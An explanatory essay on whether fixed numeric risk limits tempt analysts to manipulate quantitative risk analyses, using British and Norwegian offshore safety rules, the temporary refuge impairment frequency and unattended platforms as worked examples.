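# Do fixed numeric risk acceptance criteria encourage manipulation of quantitative risk analyses?

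## Risk limits, risk calculations and what counts as manipulation

A risk acceptance criterion, sometimes called a tolerability limit, is a number that a regulator or company sets in advance and later compares with the calculated risk of an activity, such as the yearly chance that work on an oil platform kills a given worker. Engineers calculate the risk with a quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which uses failure data, physical models and assumptions to estimate how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. The offshore oil industry in Britain and Norway and chemical plants in the Netherlands have used such criteria for decades, and writers on AI governance have proposed similar thresholds for advanced AI systems.

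The company that wants to meet a risk criterion usually also pays for the analysis. Critics therefore argue that a fixed criterion tempts analysts to adjust their assumptions until the result meets it. Defenders answer that a number is the only thing outsiders can hold a company to. Judging between these views requires knowing how a QRA produces its result and when a change to the analysis stops being ordinary engineering work.

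### How a QRA arrives at a number

The analyst first lists what can go wrong and estimates a frequency for each item, mostly from records of past failures. For each one, an event tree branches wherever the accident could develop in more than one way, and the analyst gives every branch a probability. The frequency of a particular outcome is the frequency of the initial failure multiplied by the probabilities of all the branches leading to that outcome.

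Take a gas leak on an offshore platform, with figures invented for the purpose. Records suggest one such leak every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The gas ignites with probability 0.04. If it ignites, it explodes (and does not merely burn) with probability 0.25. An explosion breaks the wall shielding the temporary refuge, the protected place where people shelter until they can leave, with probability 0.3. So leaks of this kind expose the refuge

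0.05 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.00015 times a year,

or 1.5 times in 10,000 years. A full analysis repeats the exercise for other leaks, fires and collisions and adds up the branches that end in the same harm. To keep the example small, suppose that this branch is the only one and that the criterion is one in 10,000 a year. The platform fails. If the analyst had put the chance of ignition at 0.025, the result would have been 0.94 in 10,000 and the same platform would have passed.

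Engineers do not know such probabilities well enough to rule out a difference of that size. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, who worked for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), drew on about 250 safety cases for *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (1995). Safety cases are the documents in which operators argue that they have their hazards under control. They describe an explosion analysis as covering the size of the leak, the spread of the gas, the chance of ignition, the strength of the blast and the damage it does, with large uncertainties along the way. The leak frequency at the start matters just as much. HSE's *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources* describes suitable failure frequencies as crucial to any QRA that has to demonstrate compliance with a criterion.

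*A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations* (Spouge, 1999) called risk assessment "to a large extent a do-it-yourself activity". British and Norwegian regulations at the time stated what a risk assessment had to deliver but not exactly how to carry it out, and operators and consultants kept most of the expertise and many of the data to themselves.

### Individual risk and the fatal accident rate

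A criterion needs a measure of harm, and two are common for deaths. Individual risk is the chance per year that an activity kills a given person. The Norwegian textbook *Risikoanalyse* defines it for a "statistical person" and adds up the risks of that person's separate activities, provided they do not overlap. The fatal accident rate (FAR) is the number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, and describes a group. To get from one to the other, multiply by the hours:

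individual risk per year = FAR × hours of exposure per year ÷ 100,000,000.

At a FAR of 10, a worker who spends 2,920 hours a year offshore, a third of the year, has an individual risk of 10 × 2,920 ÷ 100,000,000, or about 2.9 in 10,000 a year. A colleague who spends half the year offshore at the same FAR has a risk of 4.4 in 10,000 a year.

Two criteria listed side by side can therefore differ considerably in strictness. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, give as examples a maximum FAR of 10 and a maximum individual risk of one in 1,000 a year. For the worker with 2,920 hours, one in 1,000 corresponds to a FAR of about 34, so the FAR limit is more than three times as strict. The FAR also depends on which hours are counted. Vinnem (2021), in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser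 for risiko?*, a report to the Norwegian petroleum regulator, includes the hours that people spend off duty on the platform. This raises the exposure on Norwegian production installations in 2020 from 27.8 million working hours to 55.5 million hours in total. A single death that year would have meant a FAR of 3.6 with only working hours counted and 1.8 with off-duty hours included.

### The British bands and ALARP

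Many criteria do not simply divide risks into acceptable and unacceptable ones. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets out three bands, with these boundaries for the risk of death:

| Band | Individual risk per year | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | HSE rules the activity out in principle, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
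| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | The operator must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

Here, a "tolerable" risk is one that people live with for the sake of some benefit and expect somebody to keep under control, which is not the same as an "acceptable" risk. Vinnem gives the upper British limits as one in 10,000 for existing installations and one in 1,000 for new ones. This does not match HSE's own text, which distinguishes between the public and workers, not between existing and new installations.

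HSE calls these figures guidelines, "not intended to be rigid benchmarks", and remarks that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was one in 14,564, about a fifteenth of the limit for workers. HSE has a further criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards an event with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from studies of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

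The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") applies in the middle band. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An operator may leave out a safety measure only by showing that the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a measure that costs £2 million and brings £1 million of benefit, but ALARP may still require it. The larger the risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before the operator can refuse. Haugen and Rausand mention a factor of ten for risks close to the upper limit. In most cases, though, inspectors compare the operator's measures with recognised good practice rather than doing this calculation.

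### From honest error to falsification

Manipulation here means choosing inputs, methods, units or scope to bring the result under the criterion rather than to describe the risk better. The definition depends on the reason for a choice, so the same change can be sound practice in one analysis and manipulation in another.

In the gas leak example, the analyst may have taken the ignition probability of 0.04 from a table for the wrong equipment. Honest errors like this should sometimes overstate the risk and sometimes understate it. But a criterion can affect which ones get corrected, because an analyst has more reason to recheck the figures when the result fails than when it passes.

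Or perhaps 0.04 was deliberately cautious, and a survey of the platform's actual ignition sources now supports 0.025. Replacing it is legitimate refinement, provided the analyst documents the change and would also have made it if it had raised the calculated risk. HSE makes much the same distinction in a circular to its inspectors, *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*. A less conservative recalculation may be acceptable, but the operator must document, justify and explain any loss of caution. Recalculating the figure downwards without justification is not acceptable.

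An analyst who refines only the unfavourable assumptions is harder to catch. Suppose that the ignition figure is too high by a factor of 1.6 and that the probability of the wall breaking is too low by the same factor, at 0.3 when it should be 0.48. If the analyst corrects both, the errors cancel, the result is still 1.5 in 10,000 and the platform fails. If the analyst corrects only the ignition figure, the platform passes. That one change is accurate and well supported, and it would get through a check of the paperwork, but the result is now more than a third too low. A reviewer has to ask about the assumptions that nobody revisited to see the problem.

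A company can also change what the result refers to without changing any input. It can average the risk over the whole crew when the question concerns the most exposed group, or split one type of accident into two when the criterion applies to each type separately. The HSE circular concerns a change of unit, in which some operators or their consultants had scaled a yearly frequency by the time people spent aboard and still quoted it "per year". Such changes can be innocent, and sometimes a different unit is better, but they become suspect when a reader mistakes the new figure for the old one.

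Falsification is at the far end of the scale, where the analyst states something they know to be untrue, for example by inventing a test result or deleting a leak from the record. Lesser practices do not require an outright lie, which is one reason the middle of the scale is much harder to police.

### Weak criteria

Setting a weak criterion is different from adjusting an analysis. A company that may choose its own limit can choose one that any ordinary design will meet, without adjusting any assumptions. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020), in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier*, an evaluation for the Norwegian petroleum regulator, concluded that the criteria in use were mostly trivial to satisfy. They thought this unsurprising. From a business point of view, they reasoned, a weak criterion is the right choice because an ambitious one puts "unnecessary" constraints on the search for good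 solutions.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of manipulation. An analyst whose result is a tenth of the limit gains nothing by understating it. If fixed criteria do distort analyses, the distortion should appear where a limit is hard to meet. HSE's remark that its limits on individual risk rarely constrain anyone suggests looking at other limits. According to Vinnem, the Norwegian authorities' one-in-10,000 limit for main safety functions, such as escape routes and the main structure, has in practice been the strictest criterion for new production installations for many years.

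### Target or means of accountability

Critics argue that meeting the criterion becomes the focus of the analysis. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe an industry that uses QRA largely for "trivial" verification when it could be comparing designs or learning how accidents develop. They add that numeric criteria often lead to "mechanical" decisions that undercut management's own review, and that a probability captures only part of the uncertainty about a risk. These criticisms mostly concern wasted effort. The charge of manipulation adds a motive, because a company can avoid a redesign if the result falls just below the limit instead of just above it, and the inputs are uncertain enough to allow either result.

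Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, regard limits on individual risk as important for showing the public, which may distrust cost-benefit calculations, that a ship is safe enough. Even Abrahamsen and colleagues list a minimum level of safety, transparency and consistency among the arguments for fixed criteria, though they doubt the strength of those arguments. Vinnem fears that without limits more companies would turn to reverse ALARP, the use of cost-benefit analysis to argue that they need not adopt an accepted safety measure. Another argument in favour is that an over-optimistic ignition probability does as much harm in a qualitative judgement as in a QRA, but an inspector can find and replace it in the QRA.

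### What would count as evidence

A regulator's findings carry weight because it can compare many companies' analyses. The HSE circular establishes that some operators or consultants quoted a figure in the wrong unit, which could hide an intolerable result, but it does not establish how many did so or why. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* has 26 case studies of faults that the regulator found in practice, and these too may have been mistakes rather than manipulation.

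Analysts can give evidence about motive. *Erfaringer med akseptkriterier i engineering* (Fløttum, 2021) is a seminar talk by a principal safety adviser at the consultancy Safetec about working with acceptance criteria in different phases of a project. Consultants like this have been present when a result failed to meet a criterion. They also depend on the companies for their next contract, so they would probably understate the pressure rather than exaggerate it, and a single consultant sees only some of the projects.

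Successive versions of one analysis would be better evidence still, if outsiders could obtain them. Risk estimates tend to fall even without manipulation, because analysts often begin with cautious assumptions and replace them as the design becomes more definite. Eight downward revisions in a row would therefore be more likely than the 1 in 256 expected if upward and downward revisions were equally likely. Revisions that stopped at the first version to meet the limit would be stronger evidence of manipulation.

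Results that cluster just below a risk limit, with few just above it, suggest that someone is adjusting the design or the analysis to meet the limit. Adjusting the design is legitimate, because strengthening a wall or adding fire protection reduces the risk. Investigators therefore need to check whether the platform changed or only the assumptions. To attribute any manipulation to the fixed limit, they also need to know how analysts behave without one. Reverse ALARP offers a rough comparison, since gross disproportion has no fixed threshold, and Vinnem reports that some Norwegian companies were already practising it in 2006.

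## The British limit on losing a platform's temporary refuge

Britain requires a temporary refuge on offshore installations because of the way people died on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988. Leaking hydrocarbons vaporised and exploded, and the fires then burst high-pressure gas pipelines, which fed the blaze with several hundred kilograms of fuel a second until much of the platform collapsed into the sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. Most of them died in the accommodation block, asphyxiated by fumes, according to *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, a 1992 conference paper by Pape, the head of HSE's offshore Safety Analysis Branch. Pape thought many might have lived if they had been confident that the block would stay safe for a certain time and that they had protected routes out of it.

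Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He wanted every operator to submit a safety case, and Hansard (1990), the record of the government's statement to the House of Commons, lists a temporary safe refuge among the things the safety case had to cover. Cullen mostly left open where operators should use QRA, but he recommended that they use it to demonstrate that the refuge, the escape routes and the lifeboats met "acceptance standards", which still had to be set.

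### One in 1,000 a year, for at least an hour

HSE set the initial criteria. Pape expected companies to set their own eventually and offered some benchmarks in the meantime. The basic requirement was that the risk of losing the refuge be as low as reasonably practicable, which HSE generally expected to mean a frequency below one in 1,000 a year.

According to Pape, a temporary refuge fails if conditions inside become life-threatening before people have had time to gather, assess the situation, decide whether to leave and evacuate. The operator states how long that takes. HSE would not normally accept less than one hour, and wanted longer where an hour was too short for the installation. The temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) is the calculated number of times a year that an accident causes the refuge to fail within that period.

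The endurance time therefore affects the TRIF as much as any probability does. If smoke makes a refuge unbearable after 45 minutes, the accident counts toward the TRIF of a platform with a one-hour requirement but not of one with a half-hour requirement. Pape anticipated this and warned that a shorter time would need very stringent justification.

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* required operators to describe their arrangements for protecting people after an incident, including the refuge and the routes to and from it, but set no frequency. The maximum TRIF appeared in the first edition of the official guidance to the regulations, according to *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, a personal account that Whewell, a former director of HSE's Offshore Division, wrote for the US Chemical Safety Board. Guidance can still strongly influence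 operators when their permission to operate depends on it. Existing installations had to stop operating after 30 November 1995 unless HSE had accepted their safety cases.

The limit was moderately strict. A platform with exactly a one in 1,000 chance a year of losing its refuge has about a 2.5% chance of losing it over 25 years, and among a hundred such platforms, about one refuge would be lost every ten years. Losing the refuge does not necessarily kill anyone, since people may still get to the lifeboats. *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments*, a 1995 paper by the WS Atkins consultants Crawley, Grant and Green, gives the invented example of a 1970s platform with a TRIF of 2.3 in 1,000, more than twice the limit, but an individual risk of only 0.9 in 1,000 because its evacuation facilities are good.

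### A worked example

To calculate the TRIF, Crawley and colleagues first multiply the frequency of leaks by the probability of ignition, which gives the yearly number of fires and explosions. They then multiply this by an "impairment ratio", the fraction of those events that disable the refuge. The example below splits that ratio into the probability that the fire or explosion escalates to other equipment and the probability that an escalated accident impairs the refuge within the required time.

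Suppose a platform has one leak a year and a tenth of its leaks are medium or large. According to Brighton and colleagues, typical safety cases of the period assumed 90% small leaks, 9% medium and 1% large; all the other figures in this example are invented. Only medium and large leaks threaten the refuge, so the relevant frequency is 0.10 a year.

| | Leaks per year | Ignition | Escalation | Impairment | TRIF per year |
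| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First calculation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Lower ignition probability | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.96 in 1,000 |
| Three factors cut by a fifth | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.61 in 1,000 |

The platform fails the first calculation and passes the second. Because the factors are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by a sixth is enough to reach the limit, and cutting any three by a fifth roughly halves the result. A reviewer who saw only one of these cuts would not think it bold.

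The platform's own history is nearly useless for checking the leak frequency. The chance of seeing no leaks in ten years is 37% at 0.10 leaks a year and 45% at 0.08, so a decade without leaks hardly favours the lower figure. Pooled industry records can provide better evidence. A thousand platform-years would produce about 100 such leaks at the higher rate and 80 at the lower one, a difference that would not often arise by chance. But this platform may not resemble the average, and Pape cautioned against stretching such inferences too far.

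Lowering the ignition probability from 0.05 to 0.04 is harder to defend. Brighton and colleagues report that most analysts took their values for immediate ignition from the same two sources, and that the uncertainties were great. For delayed ignition, some analysts counted the possible ignition sources in a module, which the HSE authors considered useful for finding weak spots but partly guesswork. Such a count might well justify a lower probability, but it could hardly show that the right reduction is a fifth rather than a tenth, and with a tenth the platform still fails.

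Escalation leaves the analyst the most discretion. It requires estimates of how strong the explosion will be and how much pressure the equipment can take. Brighton and colleagues found the safety cases "disturbingly divergent" on damage. Some had damage to a module beginning at 0.3 bar and virtually complete at 0.6 bar, while others claimed that nothing significant happens below 1 bar. For the strength of the explosion, Brighton and colleagues cite work on BP's Andrew platform in which a simpler model predicted 0.5 bar and a model that included small pipework and cable trays predicted 3 bar, with a local peak of 6 bar. An analyst who combined the 0.5 bar prediction with the 1 bar damage threshold would conclude that explosions do not escalate, while one who combined the 3 bar prediction with the lower damage range would find escalation close to certain. More detailed modelling provides better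 evidence, but it is at least as likely to raise the TRIF as to lower it.

Impairment is the one factor that engineers can partly measure. They can pressurise the refuge and see how fast air leaks out, which indicates how fast smoke would leak in. A good test result is a sound reason to reduce the impairment factor from 0.6 to 0.48. Fitting better seals is also a sound reason, but then the lower figure reflects an improvement in the refuge itself.

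### What the regulator and consultants said about accuracy

Nobody involved in the 1990s seems to have believed that a TRIF was accurate to within 20%. In *An Approach to the Quantitative Evaluation of Safety*, a 1992 paper from the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, Sherrard estimated deaths from blowouts on drilling rigs but did not claim that the figure for any given incident was accurate to much better than a factor of ten. Sherrard thought the figures were fit only for comparing design options. Brighton and colleagues mention exercises in which several teams analysed the same onshore plant and obtained risks that differed by several orders of magnitude.

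Crawley and colleagues sound more confident. They tested their quick method against detailed analyses of ten Shell and BP installations, and the results were usually within a factor of two. But they compared it with other calculations, not with accidents, so the methods could agree and still be wrong. A factor of two can also decide whether a platform meets a fixed limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, one analysis could pass a platform at 0.7 in 1,000 and another could fail it at 1.4 in 1,000, and the two would still count as a match.

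The consultants dealt with this by reading the limit loosely. In another of their invented cases, a modern platform with a TRIF of 0.81 in 1,000 takes on production from three remote fields, which raises the figure to 1.1. They observe that HSE gave its value as "order of" one in 1,000, so they treat the result as a warning rather than call the risk intolerable, and they look for remedies. Shut-off valves on the new pipelines would reduce the figure to 0.82, and moving the pipeline connections to a separate platform would reduce it to 0.80. Analysts have little reason to manipulate a result of 1.1 down to 0.99 when the limit is applied this way, but inspectors also have little basis for challenging an operator who leaves the figure at 1.1 and does nothing.

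Pape hoped that analysts would lean towards pessimism where they were in doubt, and said that HSE would look for a clear account of the assumptions and of how cautious each one was. This is sensible advice, but it leaves analysts with cautious assumptions that they can relax one at a time until the result meets the limit. Pape also warned that the purpose of QRA was "not simply to satisfy some target imposed from outside", so HSE was aware of the danger before the regulations came into force.

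What HSE found once the safety cases arrived is more informative than the warnings. Brighton and colleagues concluded that differences in predicted risk between platforms might reflect methods, data and assumptions more than real differences in safety. In some instances, discussions with HSE led operators to rework their analyses, and the predicted risks changed significantly. The faults that the paper describes ran mostly in the operators' favour:

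- Some analysts considered only relatively large holes, for example those above 25 mm, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless.
- Some had not counted the individual flanges, valves and pumps that might leak, and a later review predicted significantly more leaks.
- Some had predicted fewer leaks than the platform's own operating experience suggested, and had to raise the figure.
- Analysts of drilling rigs assumed that bulkheads would give way and relieve the pressure of an explosion, using a method valid only for much lighter panels.

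Brighton and colleagues do not accuse anyone of manipulation. One would expect a list like this whether or not analysts had been choosing convenient assumptions, because a safety regulator's inspectors, reading 250 documents against a deadline, have far more reason to pursue an optimistic figure than a pessimistic one. Some of the optimism also had an innocent cause. Early in a project nobody knows where the small pipework will go, so the explosion model leaves it out and predicts too low a pressure.

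### Whewell's account

Whewell comes closer to doing so. He recalls that in the early years of the regime, specialist consultants remote from the running of the platforms prepared many of the safety cases, and QRA experts from industry and HSE argued over them at length. He says any two experts could start from the same basic data and reach different conclusions, so the results "could be manipulated to achieve the desired outcome if required".

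That sentence does not show that anyone manipulated an analysis. Whewell names no company and no altered analysis, and disagreement between experts shows only that there was an opportunity to manipulate. He does refer elsewhere to QRA's "misuse", but the example he spells out is using QRA to argue against additional safety measures, which is closer to reverse ALARP than to manipulating a TRIF. His account carries weight because few people can have seen more of these disputes from the regulator's side. But it is a retrospective defence of HSE's decision to reduce the role of QRA, and a director hears more about difficult cases than routine ones.

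He is more definite that once an installation had an overall "acceptable risk" figure, the companies were unwilling to accept further improvements, and QRA became almost a "go, no go" test of whether a platform was safe. This can happen without manipulation, because a company can calculate its risk honestly, find that it is under the limit and lose interest in reducing it further, even though British law requires it to keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements.

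The kind of calculation that Whewell saw companies use to resist changes has also led to changes. *Application of ALARP to the design of the BP Andrew platform* describes how BP's safety specialists worked alongside the design engineers to calculate how explosions, smoke and gas might impair the refuge. They found design changes that reduced both the risk and the cost of the platform. This is a project's account of its own success, and its title presents the work as an application of the ALARP principle, not of the one-in-1,000 limit. The calculations probably led to changes because the engineers did them while the design was still on paper.

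### Dropping the number

HSE eventually removed the impairment frequency from the guidance. Whewell says it did so to clarify what the legislation was meant to achieve, and his reasons mostly concern the dominance of QRA as a whole. The calculations took a great deal of effort at the companies and at HSE. They also turned the safety case, which the workforce was supposed to read and contribute to, into a document for specialists. Industry had also begun to complain.

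Many companies carried on with full QRA after the limit was removed, which suggests that the number was not the main cause of the trouble. The regulations still required a "suitable and sufficient" QRA for certain purposes, and companies that were unsure how to demonstrate ALARP fell back on elaborate calculations as a precaution. HSE responded with guidance that emphasised good practice, and in 2005 the government revised the regulations and removed the specific requirement for QRA. The decline in theoretical arguments over numbers that Whewell reports came only after these changes.

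HSE's Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006, *Guidance on risk assessment for offshore installations*, explained the change. In its central passage, which Whewell quotes, HSE said the 1992 regulations had tended to focus companies on detailed QRA, often prepared by a contractor. HSE granted that this had advanced the understanding of offshore risk. Now that this understanding was more mature, it wanted companies to use risk assessment where it added value, for example in comparing ways to reduce a risk, and it wanted managers to take back ownership of the work from contractors. It said an assessment should begin with qualitative methods and move on to partly or fully quantitative ones only where necessary.

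HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, which its inspectors used from 2006, contain some defences against the practices described above. Conclusions must take account of uncertainty. A company that uses QRA to justify leaving out a safety measure, against engineering judgement or good practice, must give the inspector a detailed explanation. The principles also warn against dividing a substantial risk into so many parts that each looks trivial.

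The emphasis for the refuge itself moved from how often it fails to how long it lasts. HSE's *Modelling smoke and gas ingress into offshore temporary refuges* describes current guidance as focused on the refuge's integrity, meaning that it stays unimpaired long enough for people to take corrective action or plan an evacuation. The report provides a model for calculating how long a refuge will stay unimpaired from pressure test results. HSE's *Temporary refuges on offshore installations* adds a similar model for heat, which is deliberately simple and can indicate how much extra insulation or a lower rate of air exchange would help.

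A simplified calculation shows why the pressure test is useful. It assumes that smoke of constant density surrounds the refuge and that the air inside mixes thoroughly. If outside air replaces the air inside *n* times an hour, then after *t* hours the smoke density inside is a fraction 1 − e^(−*nt*) of the density outside. After one hour, that is 18% with 0.2 air changes an hour and 39% with 0.5. An inspector with a fan and a pressure gauge can catch an operator who claims 0.2 when the doors leak at 0.5, but no comparable instrument exists for checking an ignition probability of 0.04.

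A required endurance time is also a fixed number, and an analyst can influence the result by choosing a mild fire, thin smoke or a generous definition of what people can tolerate. But a reader can picture a fire of a given size outside a given wall and object that it is too small, which few readers can do with a product of four probabilities. The endurance calculation leaves out how often such fires happen, so it doesn't show whether a platform faces one every 50 years or every 5,000.

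Perhaps for that reason, inspectors still use the old limit. In its circular on unattended platforms, written after the 2005 revision, HSE describes one in 1,000 a year as the generally accepted threshold of intolerability for the TRIF, and tells inspectors to ask for a review when a result is at or near it. HSE wrote the circular because operators were scaling their figures by time aboard, a practice that is useful evidence for both sides. The scaled figures no longer measured what the limit referred to, but inspectors could recognise the problem because they had an agreed quantity and unit to compare them with.

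### Testing for results bunched below the limit

A statistical test for bunching could in principle replace much of this argument about motives by comparing how many TRIFs lie just below one in 1,000 with how many lie just above.

The investigator first chooses a narrow band that extends by the same ratio on each side of the limit, such as 0.8 to 1.25 in 1,000. The investigator then fits a smooth curve to the results outside the band to estimate how many results would fall in each half of it without a limit. If the curve is flat across the band, each result there would be equally likely to fall in either half.

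The British offshore sector is small for such a test. Suppose that 250 safety cases each report one TRIF and that the results are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1 to 10 in 1,000. Only about 24 would fall in the band around the limit. Chance alone would put 17 or more of those 24 below the limit about 3% of the time, so the test could detect strong bunching but would easily miss a few altered analyses. The loose reading of the limit would make bunching even harder to detect, because an operator who considers 1.1 in 1,000 acceptable has no reason to get below 1.0.

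An investigator could test whether companies had improved their platforms or only their figures by recalculating the results for every platform in the band with the same leak frequencies, ignition probabilities and damage thresholds. If the surplus below the limit remains, it comes from the designs and the limit has worked as intended, whereas results scattered on both sides would mean that it came from the analysts' choices. Comparing safety cases from before and after HSE withdrew the figure from its guidance would also help, but only to a limited extent because inspectors kept using it.

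Operators submitted their safety cases in confidence, so HSE was far better placed than any outsider to run this test. Brighton and colleagues did publish a chart that does part of it. To see how much predictions varied between platforms with similar hazards, they compared the predicted individual risk from hydrocarbon leaks with a simple index of physical hazard for selected fixed platforms and one floating one. They calculated the index by adding up the oil, condensate and gas on board, weighting condensate three times and gas ten times as heavily as oil, and dividing the total by the platform's area, excluding accommodation. The chart shows individual risk rather than the TRIF, and covers only selected installations, so readers cannot use it to tell whether refuge results bunched below one in 1,000. But the index does provide the measure of hazard the test would need, because it doesn't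 depend on the analyst's choice of probabilities.

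## Unattended platforms: scaling risk by the hours people are aboard

Some offshore platforms have no permanent crew. Operators run them remotely and send people out only for maintenance or repairs. *Less is more*, an article by Maslin in the offshore trade press, says there are many in the southern North Sea off Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands. An accident could make the refuge on such a platform fail while nobody is there, which raises the question of whether the failure counts towards the TRIF. This question hardly matters on a permanently staffed platform.

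HSE answered yes in its circular on scaled TRIFs. It criticised operators and consultants for multiplying a yearly TRIF by the fraction of the year when people were aboard and still quoting the result "per year".

Suppose that a platform's TRIF is 2 in 1,000 a year and that people are aboard 10% of the time. The scaled figure is

0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000 a year.

The real TRIF is twice the limit of one in 1,000, while the scaled figure is only a fifth of the limit.

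If analysts did scale the figure, HSE would have expected them to quote it per number of days occupied. Ten per cent of a year is 36.5 days, so a reader who sees "2 in 10,000 per 36.5 days aboard" can work out that the risk for a full year of occupation would be 2 in 1,000. Quoting the figure "per year" leaves out the information needed for that calculation. The limit applies to how often the refuge fails, whether or not anyone is aboard. The scaled figure estimates how often in a calendar year it will fail with people aboard, and "per year" is a correct unit for that narrower measure.

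### Risk to a person and failure of a refuge

HSE allows analysts to base individual risk on exposure time but does not allow this for the TRIF. The circular gives no reasons, but they follow from the definitions. Individual risk concerns one person, and someone who is ashore cannot die in a fire on the platform, so spending less time aboard really does make a person safer over the year. If losing the refuge kills half the people aboard, and someone who was there all year would have a risk of 1 in 1,000 from such accidents, someone who was there for a tenth of the year would have a risk of 1 in 10,000.

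The TRIF describes the refuge and the accidents that threaten it. Smoke gets through a badly sealed door just as fast in the weeks when nobody is behind it, and nobody would call a lifejacket ten times more reliable because its owner sails only five weeks a year. Comparing the scaled figure with the limit would allow a refuge to be weaker the less often people used it:

| Share of the year with people aboard | Real TRIF at which the scaled figure just meets the limit |
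| --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| 10% | 1 in 100 a year |
| 1% | 1 in 10 a year |

In the last row, accidents defeat the refuge once a decade and the platform still passes.

The people who maintain unattended platforms may also visit many of them. Suppose that a crew looks after ten platforms like the one in the example and spends a tenth of the year on each. Its members take turns going ashore, so the crew is always on one of the platforms. The refuge the crew is relying on would then fail with a frequency of 10 × 2 in 10,000, or 2 in 1,000 a year, the same as if the crew had stayed on one platform all year. Yet each of the ten safety cases would report 2 in 10,000, a fifth of the limit.

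Scaling by hours aboard can understate even individual risk. If a worker divides their time equally among ten platforms, a safety case that counts only the hours on one platform includes a tenth of that worker's exposure. The scaling is valid for the risk from that platform, but an analyst must add the risks from all ten before comparing the result with a limit on the worker's total yearly risk.

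Multiplying by time aboard also assumes that accidents are spread evenly over the year. Vinnem, in his 2021 report to the Norwegian regulator, writes that work practices trigger more than half of all incidents that could have become major accidents. On an unattended platform, most of the hands-on work happens during visits. Suppose that half of the 2 in 1,000 comes from accidents that visiting crews set off while they are aboard, and that the other half is spread evenly. The frequency with people aboard is then

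0.001 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0011, or 1.1 in 1,000 a year,

which is more than five times the scaled figure and above the limit even though it leaves out every accident on the empty platform. This is only a rough illustration. Vinnem's figure covers an industry that has mostly worked on staffed platforms, and a badly tightened flange may not leak until the crew has gone home. An operator who shuts the wells before each visit could also make the visits safer than average. But an analyst who scales by time should at least show that visits are no more dangerous than the rest of the year.

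### What HSE told inspectors to do

An inspector who finds scaling has to look at the unscaled figure. If that figure is at or near the limit, HSE wants a review of the TRIF calculation, the safety case's definition of the refuge, the refuge's structure and the reasoning behind its protection. The operator should then identify and make whatever improvements are needed to make the risk of losing the refuge as low as reasonably practicable.

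The operator of the example platform could strengthen the refuge or revisit the assumptions. A platform with little electrical equipment may have fewer ignition sources than the standard figures imply, and six people with a ship alongside may need less time to evacuate than a crew of a hundred. HSE allows such changes if the operator justifies them in a revised safety case.

Whether an inspector should ask for a review depends on how close the unscaled figure is to the limit. An operator who reports a TRIF of 1 in 100,000 when the unscaled figure is 1 in 10,000 has broken HSE's rule about how to quote it, but the circular does not tell the inspector to ask for a review. That is a sensible use of inspectors' time, though the error can still do harm. When an operator weighs the cost of a better refuge against its benefit, the benefit should reflect how often people are aboard. An operator who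 starts from a TRIF already scaled to 10% and then allows for occupancy again will understate the benefit by a factor of ten.

### The Norwegian argument over short visits

Norwegian companies adopted unattended platforms later. According to Maslin, they chose between staffed platforms and seabed equipment until Statoil, faced with the cost of a seabed development, opted for a remotely controlled platform at the Oseberg field. Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, expected most new Norwegian surface installations over the next few years to be unattended. In his 2021 report, he wrote that those already in place had a bare minimum of safety systems and that crews boarded them a few times a year from special ships with a gangway. He expected companies to keep safety systems to a minimum on future ones too, to save money.

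Vinnem thinks it unclear how Norway's one-in-10,000 limit on losing main safety functions applies to a platform that is empty most of the time. It could mean that the platform must meet all the usual requirements whenever people are aboard, or that a much higher risk is tolerable during visits because they are few and short. He says companies seem to have taken the second view in their statements about these platforms. Because he criticizes that view and quotes no company, his account is better evidence that the argument was being made than of how any one company worded it.

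He compares the argument to how people tolerate helicopter flights. His 2023 paper gives a predicted rate of 80 deaths per 100 million person-hours of flight on the Norwegian shelf, and his 2021 report puts the rate on production platforms at slightly over 1 per 100 million hours. On a two-week stay with an hour's flight each way, the flights take up 0.6% of the time and account for about a third of the risk. Workers and regulators accept this, so a short exposure to a high risk can be acceptable in principle.

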